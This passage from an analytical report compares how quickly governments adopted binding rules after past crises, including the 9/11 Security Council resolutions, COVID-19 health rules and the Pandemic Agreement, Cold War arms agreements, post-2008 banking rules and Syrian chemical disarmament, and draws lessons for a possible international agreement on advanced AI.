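| Time to adoption | 17 days | About seven months |
| Open debate before the vote | None | Yes, including states outside the Council |
| Key terms | Undefined | Defined for the purposes of the resolution |
| First national reports | Within 90 days | Within six months |

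Many other governments used the extra time to object. India complained that the Council was taking on new powers to legislate for the international community, and refused to accept duties from treaties it had not joined. Nepal said the Council was trying to create something like a treaty by decree. Indonesia and Iran argued that the Charter gave the Council no legislative role. Pakistan, then a Council member, said the threat was not imminent. Others disliked the method but accepted it as an exception. Switzerland said such duties should normally come from treaties, and that the Council could step in only when the need was urgent. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal but thought there was no time for one.

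The Council still adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously. The lack of a recent attack probably slowed its adoption, but the two cases also differed in other ways. Resolution 1540 dealt with weapons that mattered greatly to several of the objecting governments. India and Pakistan both had nuclear arsenals and had stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States had also seen the Council legislate once already, in Resolution 1373. Musmeci argues that many had taken that resolution for a single response to an extraordinary event, and were alarmed to see the Council legislate again.

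### Whether the Council may legislate

Much of the legal dispute is about whether a "threat to the peace" has to be a particular situation, such as a government sheltering a terrorist group, or can be a general danger, such as terrorism itself. If a general danger is enough, the Council can make general rules against it. The Charter contains no explicit answer.

The international lawyer Stefan Talmon holds that the Council must be able to deal with abstract threats as well as specific ones. According to Musmeci, Talmon would let it act before any attack, provided the measures have a genuine link to keeping the peace. Supporters of this view also cite Article 41, which lists measures the Council may order but only as examples, so it does not rule out general duties.

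Musmeci reads Paul Szasz, a specialist in how international organisations make law, as recognising that the Charter does not give the Council law-making powers, but welcoming the results because ordinary treaty-making had fallen behind the urgent needs of the new century. Musmeci replies that the usefulness of the results does not give the Council a legal power it lacks under the Charter.

Matthew Happold, a professor of international law, argues that the Charter gives each UN body its own role and that the Council's is "essentially reactive". The body that most resembles a legislature is the General Assembly, where every state has a vote, and even it can only recommend treaties to its members. Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz had argued in 2000, before Resolution 1373 was adopted, that the Council may override states' rights as far as enforcing peace in a crisis requires, but may not make law. Such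 critics also worry that fifteen governments, five of them permanent members, would be writing rules for every other state, and that no court can directly review what they decide.

Musmeci agrees with the critics about the Council's original powers but thinks later practice has partly changed the law. Between 2014 and 2019 the Council passed four more such resolutions, mainly about people who travel abroad to fight for terrorist groups, and this time hardly anyone objected. More than 100 states endorsed Resolution 2178 in 2014, 66 sponsored the 2017 resolution, and 69 sponsored the 2019 one. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, how parties apply a treaty can help establish its meaning. Musmeci concludes that states have now accepted general rules from the Council, but only against terrorism. The objections to Resolution 1540 suggest that they would be warier on other subjects.

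On this reading, a Council resolution setting general rules for AI would start without the acceptance that counter-terrorism has built up. It might still pass, as Resolution 1540 did, but doubt about its legality would later affect how seriously governments carried it out. *The Security Council as World Legislator?* (2006), a report by New York University's institute IILJ on a panel discussion, describes a tension between responding quickly to threats and keeping the Council's decisions legitimate. If the Council stretched its powers beyond credibility, states could refuse to comply. Johnstone's *Legislation and adjudication in the UN security council* (2008) argues that regimes such as those under Resolutions 1373 and 1540 need broad support to work, so better deliberation beforehand should make them more effective.

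### The cost of leaving terrorism undefined

Resolution 1373 obliges states to punish terrorist acts severely but does not define them. Eric Rosand, an American counter-terrorism official cited by Grodin, explains that its sponsors left out definitions to avoid a long and divisive debate. The financing convention described the acts it covered, but the drafters did not include that description in the resolution.

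This left each government free to decide who counted as a terrorist. Kim Scheppele, one of the resolution's main critics, found that national definitions came to reflect "the political programs of the individual states". The UN's human rights office feared that governments would use the fight against terrorism to jail their opponents, and asked the Counter-Terrorism Committee to watch for this. Greenstock declined on the Committee's behalf, saying that other UN bodies had that job. The resolution also gave the Committee little basis for doing so, since it mentions human rights standards only in a non-binding paragraph on how states should screen asylum seekers.

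Rostow defends the omission, arguing that governments could freeze money and guard borders while other bodies debated definitions, and that a properly working legal system would also protect rights. The first argument is persuasive as an account of how the resolution passed. The General Assembly had been trying to define terrorism since 1972 without success, mainly because some governments wanted to exempt armed struggles against foreign occupation. Secretary-General Kofi Annan pressed governments again to agree in the autumn of 2001 and also failed. A few more weeks in the Council would probably not have produced a definition.

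With more time, though, the Council could have added safeguards, because those did not depend on an agreed definition of terrorism. Later counter-terrorism resolutions state that measures must respect human rights law, and in 2019 the Council for the first time asked states to consider the effects on humanitarian work such as medical aid. By then governments had been applying the 2001 rules for almost eighteen years. The lack of a definition may also partly explain why states readily accepted the later resolutions. Musmeci suggests that some states welcome these resolutions because the vague term lets governments use international law against dissent at home.

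### The veto

The Security Council can impose binding rules quickly only if no permanent member objects. In September 2001 none did, and the circumstances were unusually favourable. The United States, which had been attacked, held a veto and wrote the draft itself. Russia had its own reasons to want action on terrorism. It blamed Chechen fighters for bombings in Moscow, after which the Council took up terrorism in October 1999 under Russia's presidency. The new duties targeted terrorist groups and their funders, and did not require any permanent member to restrain its own armed forces or a leading industry.

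Limits on advanced AI would affect the United States and China most, and either could veto a resolution that restricted its own developers, even if the other fourteen members supported it after a serious shock. If the two agreed, they would need seven more votes and no veto from France, Russia or the United Kingdom. The Council could then bind every other country within days. American and Russian negotiators reached their own deal before the Council passed Resolution 2118 on Syria's chemical weapons in 2013.

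In 2001, the permanent members of the Security Council wanted the same thing from the start, so the 17 days the Council took are a poor guide to how long an AI resolution would take. In an AI crisis, most of the time might be spent getting the United States and China to agree, and the UN Charter sets no deadline for that.

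## COVID-19: emergency measures in weeks, binding rules in years

Every UN member had new binding duties within 17 days of the attacks of September 2001. COVID-19 killed millions and disrupted nearly every country, yet governments took more than four years to adopt new binding health rules. In the first three months, they and their central banks arranged emergency supplies of dollars, debt relief and a vaccine partnership without a treaty.

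The table counts days from 30 January 2020, when WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, its highest formal alert at the time.

| Date | Day | Step | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2020 | 45 | Six central banks make emergency dollars cheaper | Arrangement between central banks |
| 15 April 2020 | 76 | The G20 suspends debt payments by the poorest countries | Political commitment |
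| 24 April 2020 | 85 | WHO and its partners launch the ACT-Accelerator for tests, treatments and vaccines | Voluntary partnership |
| 1 July 2020 | 153 | The Security Council adopts Resolution 2532 on ceasefires | Resolution outside Chapter VII |
| 17 June 2022 | 869 | The World Trade Organization (WTO) relaxes patent rules for vaccines | Decision under an existing treaty |
| 1 June 2024 | 1,584 | The World Health Assembly amends the International Health Regulations | Binding on states that do not opt out |
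| 20 May 2025 | 1,937 | The Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement | Treaty, not yet in force |
| 19 September 2025 | 2,059 | The amended Health Regulations enter into force | Binding on states that did not opt out |

### From the alarm to the first joint action

Binding rules already applied to governments on the day of the declaration. In its *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020), WHO reminded them that the Health Regulations required them to share information about the outbreak. A government that seriously disrupted international travel or trade also had to send WHO its reasons within 48 hours.

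The experts advising Tedros had disagreed a week earlier about whether this was an emergency. By 30 January, China had 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths, and WHO knew of 83 cases in 18 other countries. The experts now agreed that it was an emergency but thought countries could still stop the virus from spreading. They advised against restricting travel or trade, but many governments closed their borders anyway.

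Tedros first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, day 41. By then the virus was spreading quickly in Europe and North America, and financial markets were falling. The central banks acted together four days later. If the recognition lag ended around 11 March, it took up most of the 45 days, and arranging the measure took only a few.

### Dollars, debt and vaccines without a treaty

Banks and companies around the world borrow in dollars, and in March 2020 many of them needed dollars at once. Central banks supplied the dollars through swap lines. In a swap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* (2020), a foreign central bank gives the US Federal Reserve some of its own currency in exchange for dollars. It can lend the dollars to banks at home, and it later returns them to the Federal Reserve with interest and gets its currency back.

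On 15 March 2020 the Federal Reserve and the central banks of Britain, Canada, the euro area, Japan and Switzerland cut the price of their standing swap lines by a quarter of a percentage point (Federal Reserve, *Coordinated Central Bank Action to Enhance the Provision of U.S. Dollar Liquidity*, 2020). Four days later the Federal Reserve opened temporary lines with nine more central banks, including those of Brazil, Mexico and South Korea (Federal Reserve, 2020). The original six then agreed to offer one-week dollar loans daily instead of weekly from 23 March.

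The six central banks could move this fast because they had made their swap lines permanent in 2013 and already had the legal power to use them. They only had to agree on a new price and timetable, and no parliament had to vote. Both sides also gained, because foreign banks got dollars and the United States reduced the risk that those banks would sell American assets in a panic to get them.

On 15 April the finance ministers of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and the United States, agreed to let 73 of the poorest countries postpone payments on debts to other governments. This required no treaty because each creditor was delaying payments owed to itself. On 24 April WHO, the European Commission, France, the Gates Foundation and others launched the ACT-Accelerator, which ran on voluntary contributions. Its vaccine arm, COVAX, was meant to buy doses in bulk and share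 them among rich and poor countries.

### How well the fast measures worked

The swap lines did the most to meet their goal. Foreign central banks were using about $450 billion through them by late May 2020, and demand then fell as markets calmed. The Federal Reserve was also buying huge amounts of bonds at the time, so the calm can't be credited to the swap lines alone. Most developing countries had no swap line.

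Debt relief was more modest. Forty-eight of the 73 countries took part, and by the end of 2021 they had postponed about $13 billion in payments, which they still owed. The G20 asked private lenders to offer the same terms, but almost none did.

COVAX's main target was to deliver two billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021, but it passed one billion only in mid-January 2022. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 economies. Wealthy governments had bought much of the early supply directly from manufacturers before COVAX had the money to compete. India, where COVAX's largest early supplier was based, then held back exports in the spring of 2021 to deal with its own outbreak.

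No international rule reserved a share of vaccine production for poorer countries, and a voluntary partnership could not create one. Many developing countries concluded that they needed a legal claim on doses before the next pandemic. This demand later became the hardest part of the treaty talks.

### A ceasefire resolution and a patent waiver

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a worldwide ceasefire on 23 March 2020 so that countries could fight the virus. The Security Council took until 1 July to support the call, mainly because China wanted the resolution to mention WHO and the United States refused. President Donald Trump had accused WHO of deferring to China and suspended American funding for it. The resolution passed without mentioning WHO.

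In Resolution 2532 the Council demanded an end to fighting in the conflicts on its agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days. It did not use its Chapter VII powers, and most of the fighting continued. A dispute over wording about WHO delayed the resolution for months, even though the wording would have placed no duty on China or the United States. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that responses to a crisis stall when governments contest who has the authority to lead them, and this case fits that pattern.

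The dispute over vaccine patents had more at stake. On 2 October 2020 (day 246), India and South Africa proposed that WTO members suspend patents and other intellectual property rules for COVID-19 vaccines, treatments and tests so that more factories could make them. The European Union, Britain and Switzerland objected that patents were not the main obstacle to production and that companies needed them as a reason to invest. The United States backed a waiver for vaccines in May 2021.

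The WTO normally decides by consensus, so a few opponents could hold up the proposal, and members took another thirteen months to agree. Their decision of 17 June 2022 covered only vaccines. For five years, it lets developing countries authorise production without the patent holder's consent and export the doses more freely. The existing rules already allowed such production, but mainly for a country's own market. By the time of the decision, many countries had more vaccine than their people were willing to take.

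The waiver changed how an existing treaty applied and needed no ratification, but it still took 20 months from proposal to decision, most of them at the height of the pandemic.

### Health regulations that bind unless a state opts out

The International Health Regulations avoid most of the wait for ratification. WHO's constitution allows the World Health Assembly, where all its member states sit, to adopt regulations on certain health matters. These regulations bind every member after a fixed notice period, except those that reject them or enter reservations in time. A government that does nothing is therefore bound, whereas it would stay out of an ordinary treaty.

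The Assembly adopted the latest amendments on 1 June 2024, and WHO formally notified governments on 19 September. Governments then had ten months to object, and the new rules entered into force twelve months after the notice. A 2022 amendment had shortened these periods from 18 and 24 months, but 475 days still passed between adoption and entry into force.

The opt-out method could not shorten the four years before that, when governments had to agree on the text. They proposed more than 300 changes to it. Some wanted faster reporting and stronger powers for WHO, while others wanted money and guaranteed access to medical supplies. The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026), a statement from a group that reviewed the world's response to COVID-19, says that negotiators worked until the last hour.

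One change was a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency", above the existing one. On 30 January 2020, the experts advising Tedros had asked WHO to look into an intermediate level below a full emergency, without requiring states to reopen the Regulations. They seem to have expected reopening the text to be slow. Governments reopened it anyway, and added a higher level instead of an intermediate one.

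A state can still reject the result. The United States had proposed its own amendments in January 2022, but under a new administration it rejected the 2024 package on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. An AI agreement that used this method could avoid years of waiting for parliaments, but the United States or China could opt out.

The Pandemic Agreement uses the same method for some future additions. Once the agreement is in force, its members can decide that a new technical or administrative annex will bind every member that does not object within six months (treaty text in "The World and Japan" Database, 2025).

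### The Pandemic Agreement

Political leaders from every region called for a binding pandemic treaty in March 2021, as The Independent Panel's *IGWG 6 Statement* (2026) recounts. That was fourteen months after the emergency declaration and about four months after the first large vaccination campaigns began. WHO's members agreed to negotiate at the end of 2021, began talks in 2022 and missed their first deadline in May 2024.

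*The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025) describes the last stage of the negotiations. When negotiators met in February 2025, they still disagreed about disease prevention, supply chains, technology transfer and the sharing of pathogens and vaccines. It was their first session without the United States, which had announced it was leaving WHO. In April they worked late every night for a week and finally for more than 24 hours without stopping.

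Technology transfer was the last obstacle. Developing countries wanted ways to make companies share manufacturing know-how in a crisis, but others insisted that sharing be voluntary. The negotiators settled on the phrase "as mutually agreed", with a footnote defining it as "willingly undertaken". They finished the text early on 16 April. At the Assembly in May, Slovakia unexpectedly demanded a vote, arguing that the agreement violated national sovereignty. A committee approved the agreement by 124 votes to none, with eleven abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day.

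They reached agreement partly by postponing the most difficult subject. Article 12 creates a system for pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS) but leaves its rules to an annex. "Access" means quickly sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. "Benefits" are what countries get in return, such as vaccines, money and help with manufacturing.

Under Article 12, each participating manufacturer is to make available to WHO a target of 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests it produces during a pandemic, as it produces them. It must donate at least half of that, or 10 per cent of production, and reserve the rest for WHO at affordable prices. But a treaty between states doesn't directly bind a company, so these promises depend on contracts between manufacturers and WHO. The annex has to specify which companies count as participants and what they must sign.

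Under Article 31, states cannot sign the treaty until this annex is agreed, so the delay holds up everything else in it, including parts that nobody disputes any longer. Until they sign, states also lack the limited duty that signatories normally have to avoid defeating a treaty's purpose. The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, complained that the annex was keeping the whole agreement "hostage" (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). But the link is useful to developing countries, because if the treaty entered into force without the annex, they would take on duties to monitor disease while their main demand remained unsettled.

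### The dispute over pathogens and vaccines

During COVID-19, many poorer countries shared virus samples quickly and then waited behind richer ones for vaccines. African governments want to prevent a repeat. Under their "federated model", countries or regional bodies would keep control of pathogen materials and data. Before using them, a manufacturer would have to sign a binding contract with WHO that sets out what it would give in return.

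The EU's "hybrid model" would work through existing laboratories and databases, some of them open, and give users several routes to the information. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that the EU and other industrialised countries oppose imposing full contracts on everyone from the earliest stage of research. They say this could slow science, burden small companies and encourage users to get around the system.

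A genetic sequence is easy to copy, and once it is public, a company can start designing a vaccine without a physical sample. Developing countries therefore have the most bargaining power before they release the data. Supporters of open access can cite January 2020, when China shared the virus's sequence and laboratories elsewhere quickly developed tests. But countries that had shared samples were then among the last to get vaccines, which gives supporters of binding contracts an argument for their position.

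In November 2026, Pakistan, speaking for its region, rejected the argument that manufacturers could get sequences anyway. It argued that finding data somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share faster if they can see what they get in return. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) also quotes Algeria, speaking for the African countries, as warning against "access by design and benefit by convenience".

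Despite the dispute, the two models have much in common. According to Buder, both include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, identifiers to trace each sample and its data, and binding contracts with users. They differ on who holds the data, whether users must register, whether they can download raw data, and when their obligations begin. These differences are major because they determine how much power a country keeps after it reports a new disease.

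### Where the annex stands in late 2026

Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026, but their sixth meeting ended on 1 May without agreement. WHO (2026) announced that they needed more time, and on 22 May the Assembly gave them another year. The Assembly also told them to develop the binding contracts, which makes it harder to leave benefits to voluntary promises. If they finish sooner, the Assembly could hold a special session as early as late 2026, but Buder found that people close to the talks considered this unlikely.

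The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026, again without agreement. Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, who co-chairs the talks, reported significant progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators plan further rounds in January, February and March.

Even if the Assembly adopts the annex on schedule, countries will only then begin to sign and ratify, more than seven years after the emergency declaration.

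### Why the binding rules took so long

Unequal gains and losses best explain the longest delays. All participants in the swap lines expected to benefit. The patent waiver and the access dispute both pitted countries that wanted vaccines and know-how against countries whose companies would have to provide them. The amendments to the Health Regulations, which required less of those companies, were finished a year before the Pandemic Agreement, even though the same organisation handled both. The comparison is imperfect because the amendments built on an existing text.

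Great-power rivalry clearly delayed Resolution 2532, but it cannot explain much of the later deadlock. China and the United States both joined in the G20's debt relief in April 2020, while they were already quarrelling over the virus. The United States later left the treaty talks, and some observers told Greenup and Morich that its absence might have made other delegations more constructive. The main dispute over the annex is now between the EU and a large group of developing countries. China belongs to the Group for Equity, an alliance of 33 countries that also includes Brazil, India and South Africa.

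The argument about where the virus came from made this rivalry worse. It damaged trust in China and WHO, and probably made it harder to agree on inspections and reporting. But it has little to do with how to divide vaccines. States are split differently over access than over the virus's origin, so settling the origin question would still leave the annex unfinished.

Attention also faded after vaccines arrived. Governments began negotiating the treaty after the most frightening months had passed in many countries, so they never bargained under the pressure felt in March 2020. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that at the eighth round, in September 2026, some delegations agreed that, with the stakes so high, there was no reason to rush. That same month, one of the agreement's architects warned that delay could endanger the whole process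 (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026).

More attention might have led to compromises sooner, but it would not have removed the disagreement. India and South Africa proposed the patent waiver before mass vaccination had begun anywhere, and the dispute was still unresolved at the end of the pandemic's deadliest year. By September 2026, a fast-growing Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo had given governments a new reason to hurry, but two months later they still had not agreed on the annex.

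## Agreements among a few powers: 1963, 2008 and 2013

Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement had to satisfy well over a hundred governments. A first agreement on the most advanced AI might need only two, the United States and China, because few states can build such systems. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the United States spends more on AI than China, and that together they outspend the rest of the world. If both accepted a limit, it would cover most of the leading developers, and other governments could join later.

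Limiting negotiations to a few powers doesn't remove the main objections, though. According to the same paper, the United States sees no reason to restrain its AI industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home, and China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to the inner workings of its models.

In three earlier crises, a few powers did reach agreements. The table counts the days from each shock.

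| Agreement | Shock | Political agreement | Legal commitment | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline | Cuban missile crisis, made public on 22 October 1962 | 241 | 241 | 312: the link opens |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Same | 276 | 353 | Both sides had already stopped testing in the atmosphere |
| Financial Stability Board | Failure of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | 199 | None | 284: first meeting |
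| Basel III bank rules | Same | 727 | National laws only, from 2013 | 3,760: planned end of phasing in |
| Syrian chemical weapons | Ghouta attack, 21 August 2013 | 24 | 37 | 306: the declared stockpile has left Syria |

### The hotline

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. Delays hampered communication between their governments, according to HISTORY.com's *Hotline established between Washington and Moscow* (2009).

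Both governments had already proposed a faster link. The United States included one in a draft disarmament treaty in April 1962, and the Soviet Union added a similar idea to its own draft in July. But both drafts were plans for general disarmament with little chance of success, and the Soviet Union would not separate its measures from the rest of its plan. On 12 December, 51 days after the crisis became public, American negotiators suggested that governments could adopt some measures against accidental war separately. The crisis had made both sides willing to agree on a small, useful measure without the rest of the disarmament plans.

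Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and it entered into force that day. The hotline was a teletype link that printed written messages, not a telephone as is popularly imagined. Its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. An annex settled the practical details, including who would pay for each stretch of cable and who would supply the spare parts. The link opened on 30 August, 71 days after the signing.

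The hotline was easy to accept because it limited nobody's weapons and needed no inspectors. Both sides gained from it equally, and either could ignore it. Even so, the two governments took eight months to agree on it, though both had asked for a link before the crisis. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the hotline to prevent the Soviet Union from misreading the movements of American ships in the Mediterranean. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend similar channels for an AI crisis.

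### Ten days of talks after eight years

The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions that spread no radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled the text on 25 July. A State Department history, *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, attributes this speed to years of discussion that had clarified views and narrowed the disagreements.

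Those discussions began in May 1955, when the Soviet Union proposed an end to testing. Public alarm had grown since March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll exploded with almost twice the expected force. Its fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces how inspection then became the main obstacle.

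In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides studied how to detect secret tests and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts would pick up explosions in the atmosphere as small as one kiloton, equal to a thousand tons of TNT. The network would detect only 90 per cent of underground explosions of five kilotons or more. The shaking from a buried bomb can resemble a small earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union wanted what amounted to a veto over such visits.

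All three powers stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, and by the spring of 1960 they were close to a deal. They had agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend for a time. The leaders were due to meet in Paris in May to settle the length of that suspension and the number of inspections. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Soviet territory, and the chance of an agreement disappeared. A sudden crisis can therefore end a negotiation as well as speed one up. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a dispute over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

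By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union seemed close to agreeing on the number of inspections. The United States had once asked for 20 a year but now treated eight to ten as enough, and President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered two or three. But the two sides also disagreed about how an inspection would work, and Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies. In his memoirs he said he also objected because they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

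The Cuban crisis made both leaders keener on a treaty but did not settle these disputes. They reached agreement by dropping the ban on underground tests, which would have required inspectors. Secret messages and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy on 10 June improved relations. On 2 July, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, Khrushchev said that a ban covering only the atmosphere, space and the sea was feasible because it avoided the inspection problem. The United States had suggested such a ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962.

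On the first day in Moscow, Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, and his British counterpart, Lord Hailsham, saw no point in arguing. They said for the record that they would have preferred a full ban and went ahead with the limited one. Khrushchev did not press his demand for a non-aggression pact.

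China gave both sides another reason to agree. It was quarrelling with the Soviet Union and preparing its first nuclear test. Kennedy hoped a treaty would pressure China to stop its preparations, and Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as almost the only country refusing to co-operate.

The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 after almost three weeks of debate, and it entered into force on 10 October, 77 days after the negotiators had initialled it. America's military chiefs could have blocked it in the Senate, but they supported it once the White House accepted their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. The superpowers could comply immediately because neither had tested in the atmosphere since 1962.

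Agreement came nine months after the Cuban crisis but more than eight years after the first Soviet proposal. The longer period is the better guide to how long it takes to negotiate such a treaty from scratch.

The treaty ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests, which Burr and Montford call a significant success for public health. It did much less to slow the arms race. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years, while the superpowers kept developing weapons through routine underground tests. States adopted a comprehensive ban only in 1996, and the United States has never ratified it. The 1963 treaty dealt with fallout, the part of the problem that had alarmed the public and that each side could monitor from outside the other's territory.

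### The financial crisis: rescue first, rules later

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Banks around the world became afraid to lend to one another because they couldn't tell which would collapse next. Governments quickly took emergency measures to keep the financial system running, but took much longer to agree on new rules to make another collapse less likely.

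On 18 September, three days after the failure, the US Federal Reserve used swap lines to make more dollars available through five other central banks, as it did again in 2020. On 8 October six central banks cut their interest rates together. Finance ministries guaranteed bank debts and put public money into failing banks, in the United States through the Troubled Asset Relief Program. None of this required a treaty, because each institution used powers it held under its own country's law or obtained from its own parliament.

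G20 finance ministers had been meeting since 1999, but the group's national leaders first met on 14 and 15 November 2008, in Washington, two months after Lehman failed. They issued a non-binding declaration and action plan. They also promised not to raise new trade barriers for a year, and most of them soon broke that promise in some way.

At their second summit, in London on 2 April 2009, the leaders created the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks to the financial system and co-ordinate the bodies that write its rules. They could do this in less than seven months because they were mostly enlarging an existing body, the Financial Stability Forum. The board's charter creates no legal duties, so no parliament had to approve it. The board first met in late June.

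New rules for banks took much longer. Basel III requires banks to hold more capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. It raised the minimum held in common shares from 2 to 4.5 per cent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent. Central bank governors and supervisors agreed on these figures on 12 September 2010, almost exactly two years after Lehman failed, and published the full text that December.

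Basel III does not bind states under international law, so each country had to write it into its own rules. The European Union and the United States began applying their versions in January 2014. The agreed timetable began in 2013 and ended in 2019, more than ten years after the crisis. Much of that delay was deliberate, because banks that had to find new capital immediately might have cut their lending while the economy was still weak. Like the 1986 nuclear conventions, the rules were meant for the next disaster, so governments could wait to apply them.

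Some of the resulting rules now apply without new negotiation. Regulators score the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces stricter supervision and higher capital requirements. Wilkinson and colleagues note that people still dispute whether the overall response succeeded. They also note that, because the work was left to a small group, poorer countries had little say in the rules even though they suffered from a crisis that began in the United States.

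### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States blamed the government of Bashar al-Assad, and on 31 August President Barack Obama said he wanted to strike it and would ask Congress for approval. On 9 September his secretary of state, John Kerry, remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons. Russia, Assad's most powerful ally, took up the idea within hours.

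Kerry and the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, reached a deal in Geneva on 14 September, the third day of talks (PBS NewsHour, *U.S. and Russia reach agreement on Syria weapons*, 2013). Their countries' UN ambassadors circulated the text in *Letter dated 19 September 2013* (Churkin and Power, 2013). The deal gave Syria a week to list its weapons, set a target of eliminating them in the first half of 2014, and required Syria to give inspectors immediate access to any site.

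The threat of force explains much of Syria's consent. The Arms Control Association judged, in a commentary published with the framework (*U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons*, 2013), that Assad had little choice but to co-operate if he wanted to avoid strikes. The threat also gave Russia a reason to persuade its ally to agree. Obama was not sure of winning the vote in Congress, so a deal probably suited him too.

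The negotiators needed more than a threat to produce a disarmament plan in two weeks. They could rely on the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that bans these weapons and requires their destruction. Governments had spent more than a decade negotiating it, and Syria was one of the few countries that had not joined. Syria joined on the day of the Geneva deal and agreed to apply the convention provisionally, so its duties began at once instead of a month later.

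The convention also let the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections, set the schedule for destroying the weapons of states that joined late. The United States and Russia could therefore draft a decision for the council's 41 members to adopt, without opening a new treaty, and the council adopted it on 27 September. The OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) required inspections to start by 1 October and Syria to destroy its production equipment by 1 November. It also let the organisation rehire inspectors who had recently left. The first team reached Damascus on 1 October, four days after the decision. Governments could not have sent a team that quickly if they had first had to recruit and train inspectors.

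Hours after the OPCW decision, the UN Security Council (2013) unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which made the plan binding on Syria. The Geneva framework had called for Chapter VII measures if Syria broke its promises. The resolution repeated this commitment but set no penalty in advance, so punishing Syria would take another vote, which Russia could veto.

### The weapons Syria did not declare

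The last of the declared chemicals left Syria by sea on 23 June 2014, 306 days after the attack and during a civil war. Other countries had destroyed all of them by January 2016. Inspectors also confirmed that all 27 production facilities Syria had declared were destroyed.

However, the OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete. By October 2024 Syria had amended it 20 times, each time admitting to something it had left out, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights. The OPCW's investigators found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons in three attacks in March 2017. In July 2020 the OPCW gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored those weapons. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the other members suspended some of its rights. The Security Council never imposed the promised Chapter VII measures, and Russia and China vetoed an attempt to impose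 sanctions in 2017.

The truth began to come out only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government has worked with the inspectors, who found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) adds that more than 100 sites beyond the 26 declared ones may have been involved in the programme. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Russia's delegate questioned the findings and said they needed careful, depoliticised checking. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that by September Syria had destroyed at least 42 bombs, its first such destruction since 2014.

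Inspectors had held the right to visit any site since 2013, but to use it they needed to know where to look and needed a government that would let them work safely. The agreement removed a large arsenal within a year, but some hidden weapons still remained when the government that had concealed them fell, more than eleven years after the deal.

The Syrian case was the fastest of the three, with binding rules in 37 days, but the United States and Russia made that deal to disarm Syria and gave up no weapons of their own. In an AI agreement, the United States and China would have to restrain their own developers, and neither could safely threaten the other with air strikes to get its consent.

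## Why some crisis agreements are fast, and what they leave out

After the crises described so far, governments took from 17 days to more than eight years to agree. The table shows the number of days from each shock or, for COVID-19, from WHO's declaration of 30 January 2020. It omits Resolution 1540 because no shock came just before it.

| Shock | Instrument | Days to adoption | Days to binding force | Prepared text | Existing institution | Limited something powerful states wanted to keep |
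|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
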